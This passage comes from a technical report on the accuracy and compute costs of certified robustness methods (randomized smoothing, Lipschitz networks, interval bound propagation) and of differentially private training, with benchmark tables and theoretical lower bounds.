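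Orthogonal layers prevent this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and the same is true of any number of them in a row. The ReLU activation never stretches distances, but it discards information by setting negative values to zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of numbers and so preserves their overall size. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), the product bound is tight when a network combines MaxMin with orthogonal layers.

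#### Training and design costs

An ordinary gradient update generally leaves an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal. Many earlier networks therefore train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one, using computationally intensive operations such as matrix inversion. *Orthogonium* (2026), which presents a software library for orthogonal networks, says that these networks also typically need longer training to converge.

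*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the overhead by updating the orthogonal matrix directly. Each update multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly would be slow, but the updates are so small that the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. The training procedure corrects the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data.

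This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update of a layer, regardless of batch size. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide that processes 100,000 vectors per batch, this would add about 7% to the computation of ordinary training. Hu and colleagues compared training times on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. BRONet is the network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and LiResNet is an earlier design.

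| Model | Parameters | Minutes per pass through ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger version | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet and trains 15% faster. Some of this speed comes from number formats. LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed with them and needed 32 bits, and BRONet uses complex numbers that take about as much memory as 64-bit ones. The table has no ordinary network of the same size, so it shows how much the overhead has fallen from one Lipschitz network to another but not how much remains.

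The designer also has to give up standard components. Attention, the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from different parts of an input, has no simple Lipschitz bound. LipNeXt instead shifts some of its internal values one position up, down, left or right, and uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues proved that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, only shifts preserve distances exactly (apart from changing the sign). A developer who wants this kind of certificate therefore has to train a new model, whereas denoised smoothing can certify an existing transformer.

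The constraint also limits what the network can learn. Chiron and colleagues explain that a small Lipschitz constant prevents sharp changes in the scores, which makes it harder for the network to separate classes whose examples lie close together.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the ℓ∞ box around an image and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the rule:

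lowest output = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest output = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight gives its lowest result when its input is lowest, and a negative weight when its input is highest. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction cannot change anywhere in the box.

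IBP's bounds are valid but become too wide, because IBP treats each number as independent of the others. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU, so its value lies between 0 and 0.2. Another computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next layer adds these two values, IBP gives a range of 0.8 to 1.4. The true maximum is 1.2, because the first neuron reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and the second reaches 1.2 only when x₂ is 0.6. The interval is 50% too wide after two layers, and such errors compound in deeper networks.

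A partial remedy is to bound the difference between two classes' scores directly, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). But an ordinary deep network usually gives intervals far too wide for any certificate, so developers have to train the network to produce narrow ones. At each training step, they calculate the worst-case scores, with the correct class at its lowest and the others at their highest, and adjust the weights to improve them. This makes the network both robust and easy for IBP to analyse. Making it easy to analyse can eliminate useful features along with fragile ones. In a related method that trains on a different kind of bound, many weights became exactly zero.

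Interval calculations take at most four times as much compute as ordinary ones, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025). When the weights are fixed and only the input varies, each layer needs about two matrix multiplications instead of one, in both training and certification. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports certification times of about 0.02 milliseconds per image on a GPU for several networks. This is 16 to 41 times faster than an earlier tool, which itself took less than a millisecond. Because the extra compute is modest, the main drawback of IBP is the accuracy a network loses by having to keep its intervals narrow.

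### Paying once or for every prediction

Measured by extra inference compute, as Leike proposed, the three methods are very far apart.

| Method | Main cost before deployment | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Training on noisy images, or a pretrained denoiser | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Lipschitz network | New architecture and slower training | 1 |
| Interval bound propagation | Training on worst-case scores | about 2 |

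How much the compute for smoothing certificates matters depends on how many a developer needs. Training on an image takes about three times as much compute as making a prediction. A hundred passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million images therefore use as much compute as 390 million predictions, or 3,900 smoothing certificates with 100,000 copies each. If another method doubled the training compute but certified each image in one run, it would use less compute overall than smoothing after about 3,900 certificates. Smoothing would use less for an audit of 1,000 test images, but it would be impractical for a car that has to certify every camera frame.

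A developer could also certify a sample of images before deployment and then classify each user's image by a vote over 100 noisy copies, which reduces the compute multiplier to 100. Smoothing would still protect users, but they wouldn't know the certified radius for their own image. The comparison also doesn't account for differences in accuracy between the methods. On ImageNet, denoised smoothing certifies far more images at radius 1 than LipNeXt does.

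### Cheaper smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Some of the computation that smoothing needs at inference is easy to avoid. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer copies for easy images, or reuse results from a closely related classifier. Another approach updates the confidence bound as votes come in, so that sampling can stop early without weakening the proof. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this reduced the time per certificate from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

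Lei and colleagues instead reduced the compute needed for each vote by training one network to both denoise and classify. This reduced inference compute 85-fold on average compared with diffusion-based methods. The network needs special training, so some of the computation moves from inference back to training.

Larger savings tend to weaken the guarantee. Lin and colleagues cut certification time to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet by replacing the noisy copies with a mathematical approximation of how the network responds to noise. Their confidence bound covers only sampling from the approximation, not the approximation's own error, although they describe the result as a formal certificate. That error seems to be large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, their method reports 85.4% accuracy before any perturbation, while voting over real noisy copies, with the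 same amount of noise, gave 8.4%. The fast results therefore cannot be proofs about the real vote, and their high certified accuracy is not comparable with that of ordinary smoothing.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a trade-off that reduces the computation needed for certification. The method runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will encounter, and uses the results to choose a confidence threshold for a quick test. A new image passes if the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy is above the threshold. The quick test replaces 1,950 network runs with one. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction.

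The new guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their label. It does not rule out an error on any particular image, and the errors may be concentrated in a rare class. It also fails if the images in deployment differ from those used to set the threshold.

The quick test works best for small perturbations. Its threshold has to allow for an attacker who moves images towards approval. By the smoothing formula, this lowers the error rate permitted during calibration from 5% to 2.7% at radius 0.14 and to 0.4% at radius 0.5 (with σ = 0.5). On ImageNet, the test approved 56% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and 29% at radius 0.5, compared with 55%. Developers can recover the missing approvals by running the full certificate on every image that fails the quick test. At radius 0.14, this takes 829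 runs per image on average, which reduces computation 2.4-fold instead of the 39-fold achieved by the quick test alone.

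## How much accuracy certified robustness costs at different scales

A certifiably robust classifier usually labels fewer ordinary images correctly than a standard one, which affects all its users, even if no one attacks it. It also cannot certify all of its correct answers, so its certified accuracy is lower than its clean accuracy. That gap matters only if someone might attack, and even then an uncertified answer may be right.

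Improvements to randomized smoothing have reduced the loss of both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' original version classified 67% of test images correctly and certified 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised clean accuracy to 82.8% and certified accuracy to 71.1% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. Their classifier scores 88.6% without smoothing, so smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points. The system labeled another 11.7% of images correctly but could not certify them at that radius.

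Both losses grow quickly with the radius. The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results on 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Certified accuracy | Correct but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 5.8 | 71.1 | 11.7 |
| 1.0 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 54.3 | 22.8 |
| 1.5 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| 2.0 | 60.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| 3.0 | 60.0 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 46.9 |

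Even a radius of 3.0 is small. An ImageNet picture at this resolution has about 150,000 numbers, so a perturbation of length 3 spread evenly across them changes each by only two brightness levels out of 255.

Clean accuracy falls in steps because Carlini and colleagues tried three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and reported the best result for each radius. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 0.80 at σ = 0.25 or above 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Radii above 1.60 therefore need σ = 1.0, which means the classifier has to recognise much noisier images.

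The table therefore describes several systems, and a developer has to choose one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) repeated the experiment in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A system with σ = 0.5 certified 64.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, while one with σ = 1.0 certified only 47.8% at radius 0.5 but 24.0% at radius 2.0.

The best noise level also differs from image to image, so Sun and colleagues added a network that chooses one for each image. The usual proof assumes the noise level is the same everywhere, but they proved it only has to be constant within the certified ball. They therefore use smoothing to certify both the noise level and the label, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. This single system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0, and took about 60% longer per certificate than ordinary smoothing. It still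 does worse at each radius than the better of the two fixed noise levels, so a developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be loses a few percentage points of certified accuracy.

### Smoothing results since 2022

Some of the loss at large radii was avoidable. A diffusion model never estimates the noise perfectly, so the image it returns differs from the original, and the difference grows with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, using an attack to find noise that would make them especially misleading. Their system certified 74% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. In the same tests, Carlini and colleagues' method without fine-tuning certified 62%, 54% and 13%.

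Clean accuracy improved too, from 73% to 79% at the smaller radii and from 59% to 68% at the larger ones. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so most of these figures have a margin of error of eight to ten points either way. The improvement at radius 3.0 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports even higher certified accuracy at large radii, with 58% at a radius of 1.0 and 43% at 3.0. Its clean accuracy is 65%. The method adds more noise to some parts of an image than to others. Such noise naturally certifies an ellipsoid rather than a ball, so the results may not be directly comparable with those of ordinary smoothing.

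Developers can also raise certified accuracy by using more compute at inference. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ran the full denoising process several times on each noisy copy and took a vote, which improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 7% on average. Because denoising takes most of the time, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoised each copy only once, then classified it several times with a little fresh noise. For 10,000 copies of one image, even single-step denoising took 553 seconds, while classification took 11.

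Zhang and colleagues report 53.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 but 48.2% at radius 1.0. These cannot both be their best results, since any image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0.

Newer methods are not always more accurate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, the best of the methods it compares, but Carlini and colleagues reached 38.1% four years earlier using models trained on extra data. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods certify more ImageNet images than its own method, which runs 9 to 12 times faster.

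### Small changes to every pixel

Research on interval bounds mostly uses ℓ∞ limits. The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, which allow each pixel value to change by up to two or eight brightness levels. The larger limit is demanding because changing every value by eight levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares its method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and SortNet is a specialised Lipschitz network.

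| Benchmark | Interval bounds alone | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 67.7 / 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-CERT starts with a network that has gone through adversarial training, which makes it robust but almost impossible to certify. A new network of the same design then learns to match the first one's predictions even when an attack has altered the image. At the same time, it trains on worst-case scores from interval bounds, so that a verifier can certify it. The training loss is

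(1 − α) × mismatch with the first network + α × worst-case loss

On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Clean accuracy rose as they reduced α. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the bounds had too little influence. Training on interval bounds alone therefore loses more accuracy than certification requires. At 8/255, though, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of interval bounds alone. That baseline is strong because it comes from a benchmark whose developers retuned the older methods and generally got better results than the original papers.

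The two networks in AD-CERT have the same seven-layer design, so comparing them shows how much accuracy provability costs beyond robustness that researchers only test by attack. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Limit | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
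| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The figure of about 0 means the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points at the smaller limit and 19.9 at the larger one, but accuracy under attack by only four or five points. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy is less than a point below its accuracy under attack, so the verifier misses very few robust predictions. Almost all of the accuracy loss comes from how training has to change the network to make it certifiable.

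### Larger Lipschitz networks

Lipschitz networks have certified far fewer ImageNet images than smoothing, but most of them had at most 32 million parameters, so they might have been too small. Hu and colleagues tested this with LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters. They trained separate networks for radius 1 and for 36/255 (about 0.14). The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on ImageNet.

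| Network | Parameters | Radius 1 | Radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 / 14.2 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | – | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2 / 21.1 | 55.9 / 40.3 |
| LipNeXt, larger version | 2 billion | 41.0 / 22.4 | 57.0 / 41.2 |

The largest LipNeXt has about 40 times as many parameters as LiResNet. Its clean accuracy is 22 points higher, but its certified accuracy at radius 1 is only eight points higher, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 18.6 points for LipNeXt and 4.6 for LiResNet. The two networks also have different designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

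To measure the effect of size alone, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks of different widths and depths on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a radius of 1. Width is how many numbers the network keeps for each position in the image, and depth is the number of layers. The network in each row of the table has about twice as many parameters as the one above it.

| Width (32 layers) | Clean / certified | Depth (width 2,048) | Clean / certified |
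|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each doubling of model size through added width raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Extra depth stops helping after 64 layers. At one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, but five models with very different shapes all scored between 28.6% and 30.0% certified accuracy.

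On the full dataset, widening LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time and raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 0.14. At 1.3 points per doubling, it would need about 25 more doublings, or over 20 million times as many parameters, to reach the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues certified at radius 1. This is not a forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not close the gap. Smoothing also benefited from models pretrained on extra data, while Hu and colleagues used only ImageNet and left training on larger datasets to future work.

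### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

A shortage of data can make a larger network less robust. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The table shows how LipNeXt's results changed when Hu and colleagues made the network larger and then added images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
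| 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without synthetic images, the larger network was 3.5 points more accurate on clean images but 2.6 points less accurate at the largest radius. This is robust overfitting, in which the robustness a network learns around its training images does not carry over to new ones, and it cannot be detected from clean accuracy alone.

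Synthetic images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points, and its clean accuracy by 3.2. With those images, enlarging the network to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at every radius, though by less than a point at the largest. BRONet, with only 68 million parameters, gained even more from synthetic images at that radius, rising from 42.5% to 54.5%.

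Synthetic images help less on ImageNet, which has far more real images. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 by about three points, to 40.7%. That is within half a point of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which is 23 times as large but was trained without synthetic images.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws for adversarial training, whose robustness researchers test by attack but do not prove. They used CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, and trained image classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, from poor to very good. One of the fitted formulas is

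loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images reduce E, so poor images limit robustness no matter how many of them a developer generates.

As compute increases, network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate if the training images are good, much as in ordinary language model training. The previous record holder used too large a network for its compute. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under attack, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% with the same training compute.

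Bartoldson and colleagues then used more than 10²¹ FLOPs to train a larger network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 73.71%, a record at the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%, about six points below the best ordinary classifiers.

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training. An ordinary step takes about as much compute as three predictions, and an adversarial step takes about as much as 27. The attack accounts for 21 of these. It runs the network once on the clean image, then takes ten steps, each of which uses two predictions' worth of compute to run the network and compute how to change the image. Updating the weights accounts for the other six, twice the ordinary amount, because the loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images.

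This ninefold multiplier leaves out the extra data and the larger network. Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary classifier with 36 million parameters that was trained on CIFAR-10 alone and scored 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, more than the robust record holder. The compute multiplier for matching an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy is therefore much larger than nine.

The scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90%, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs to match them. That is about three million times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and would take 25,000 modern GPUs about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments and assumes current training methods, so it mainly shows that adding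 compute alone is not practical.

The record of 73.71% under attack is about twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy at the same limit. Most of the difference comes from scale and data rather than the need for a proof, since AD-CERT's small network scored only 42.0% under attack even after ordinary adversarial training. Certified training might gain less from scale, because interval bounds become looser in deeper networks.

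### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

People score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, partly because an attack can change what an image shows. The images are 32 pixels wide, and changing each pixel by eight brightness levels can be enough to make a horse look like something else, yet "horse" is still scored as the only right answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, tried to label these attacked images. The three people also labelled the original versions, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones. Assuming people would correctly label every attacked image that the network did, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

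Some of the labellers' wrong answers were mistakes, so the researchers counted an attacked image as still fitting its label if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, which suggests that the images looked like another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

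Invalid images therefore account for 727 of the network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. These errors should not count against the network, because no classifier should give the answers the test requires for those images. Without them, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The exact share is uncertain because the study was small and the labellers were not independent of the research team.

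The same problem limits certified accuracy. A certificate at 8/255 requires a classifier to give every image in the box the same label. If one of those images clearly shows a different animal, a classifier that agrees with people will label it differently, so it can't be certified. This explains little of the present loss, since the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is about 40%, far below a ceiling of 90%. The problem would matter much more if certified accuracy approached that ceiling.

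## How much of these costs is unavoidable

Private or robust training can lose accuracy because the guarantee itself rules out the best answers, because there is too little data, or because current methods are poor. Only the loss from the guarantee is certain to remain however methods improve, so anyone using these losses to estimate alignment overhead needs to know how large it is. Experiments cannot isolate it, because a better method may later reduce the measured loss. A theorem can isolate it by proving that no algorithm does better under certain assumptions, but real networks often do not meet them.

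### Privacy in simple models

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a lower bound for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and has no false minima. Fitting a line by least squares is one example. They assume that the parameters stay within a bounded region and that no example's loss changes faster than a fixed rate as the parameters move. For every private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is then a dataset of n examples on which the average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least about

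√p / (n × ε)

where p is the number of parameters. (The paper gives the total over all examples, which is n times larger.)

The proof uses a simple task. Every example is a list of p numbers, each either +1/√p or −1/√p, and the model has to find the direction in which the examples point on average. In the hard datasets, the examples almost cancel out. On these datasets, an algorithm that found the direction accurately could compute the average accurately, and earlier work had proved that no private algorithm can do that. Bassily and colleagues also proved that a noisy form of gradient descent, similar to DP-SGD, comes close to the bound, so a better algorithm could improve little on such problems.

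More data reduces the error that privacy adds. With a million parameters and ε = 1, the bound on this error is 0.001 for a million examples and 0.00001 for 100 million (ignoring constants). Models trained without privacy also make errors because they see only a sample of the possible data. For an important class of convex problems, this sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so it is 0.001 for a million examples and 0.0001 for 100 million, which is ten times the error from privacy at that size. For a fixed model and a fixed ε, privacy therefore becomes a negligible part of the total error as the dataset grows.

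The loss also depends on the exact guarantee. If δ has to be zero, the factor of √p in the bound becomes p, which makes the bound a thousand times larger for a model with a million parameters.

The bound is for convex problems, and training a neural network is not one. It also describes the worst possible dataset rather than a typical one. With VaultGemma's billion parameters, 13 billion sequences and ε of 2, the formula gives about one millionth of a unit equal to the maximum rate of change of the loss multiplied by the width of the parameter region. Nobody knows how large that unit is for a language model, so this is not a prediction. But unless the unit is enormous, the theorem explains very little of VaultGemma's lag of roughly five years.

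### Privacy and rare cases

A different argument applies to data with many rare cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles, and most combinations are rare. Many subpopulations will appear only once in a training set. If nothing else in the data indicates the right label for that example, the model can learn it only from the example itself.

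Feldman defines how far a model memorizes an example's label as how much more probable the model is to predict that label when the example is in its training data than when it is left out. Memorizing an unusual example improves accuracy on similar cases if they recur, but is useless if the example is a true outlier, because nothing like it will appear again. These two kinds of example are indistinguishable to an algorithm that has seen only one, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

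He proved that each such example the model gets wrong adds a fixed amount to its expected error, equal to the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each one the model fails to learn adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, so its error is about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47) higher than the best possible error of about 15%.

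Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization, and a smaller ε limits it more. Suppose the model would predict a label correctly 10% of the time without the example. Adding the example can multiply the probability of a right answer, or divide that of a wrong one, by at most e^ε. Ignoring δ, these limits and Feldman's numbers give the following results.

| ε | Highest chance of getting a one-off example right | Minimum accuracy lost, in points |
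|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.002 |

In this model, most of the loss on rare cases is unavoidable when the privacy guarantee is strong, but almost all of it is avoidable at ε = 8. De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier still lost about 18 points of accuracy at ε = 8. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 failed to learn invented facts even at ε = 13, where the definition of differential privacy would allow almost complete memorization. These failures must come mainly from DP-SGD or small datasets, rather than from differential privacy itself.

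Experiments support Feldman's account of why ordinary networks memorize. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), his follow-up with Chiyuan Zhang, found that networks memorize many training examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. The theory also fits the finding that private training harms small groups most. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

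The amount a model must memorize can also shrink as the training set grows. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) considers how much information a model must retain about its particular training examples, beyond information about the task itself. For some classification problems, the minimum is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the dimension of the data and n is the number of training examples.

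### A limit on DP-SGD's noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, ask how small the noise multiplier σ can be before privacy fails. They analyse one pass through a shuffled dataset with M updates, so each record contributes to exactly one update. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients. Subtracting that sum leaves M samples of noise, one of which also contains the target's gradient if the target's record is in the dataset.

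Measured in units of the noise, the target's gradient can raise one of the M values by 1/σ. The largest of M pure-noise values is usually no more than about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is greater than that, the attacker can detect the target fairly well just by checking whether the largest value is unusually high. Ertan and van Dijk therefore prove that either

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M)

or the attacker does much better than guessing. With 390 updates, the threshold is 0.29. Below it, the attacker's rates of false alarms and missed detections can add up to 0.56 or less, whereas guessing gives 1. Sampling each batch independently, as in the standard version of DP-SGD, leads to the same threshold with a somewhat weaker conclusion about the attacker.

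The threshold falls slowly as M grows. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet and still 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that larger datasets cannot remove this bottleneck. But the noise that affects learning is σ divided by the batch size, and a developer with more data can use larger batches. On ImageNet, raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 increases the threshold from 0.24 to 0.26 but reduces the noise on the averaged gradient at the threshold by a factor of 3.7.

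The threshold is also too low to limit private training today. At σ = 0.29 on CIFAR-10, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25 passes, so a developer who wants a useful guarantee already needs much more noise. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is nearly three times the threshold for its number of updates.

In their experiments, noise at the threshold lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes with batches of 128. With batches of 512, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 61.9%. They had chosen the learning rate and other optimizer settings for training without noise, and say they were not aiming for the best accuracy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% with a far stronger privacy guarantee (ε = 8), so most of the drop to 43.4% is avoidable.

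Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, who knows far more than someone who can only query the finished model. They do not claim that private learning is infeasible. A definition of privacy that assumes a weaker attacker might need less noise, but it would also give weaker protection.

### When accurate features are fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, even with unlimited data and compute. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time and is hard to change. The other d features are noisy numbers, each with standard deviation 1 and an average of +η for one class and −η for the other.

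Each noisy feature alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them predicts it well. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, that average has a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can swap the two means, which makes a classifier that relies on these features wrong more than 99% of the time.

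An attacked example from class +1 now looks the same as an ordinary example from class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. The reliable feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of clean accuracy that the classifier gives up can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
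|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The required loss of accuracy is small here, since a classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attack. It would be larger if that feature were less informative. The theorem also assumes an attacker strong enough to reverse the fragile features completely. Whether real images are like this is an empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues found the expected pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where letting a simple classifier also use weakly informative pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

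### When robust learning needs more data

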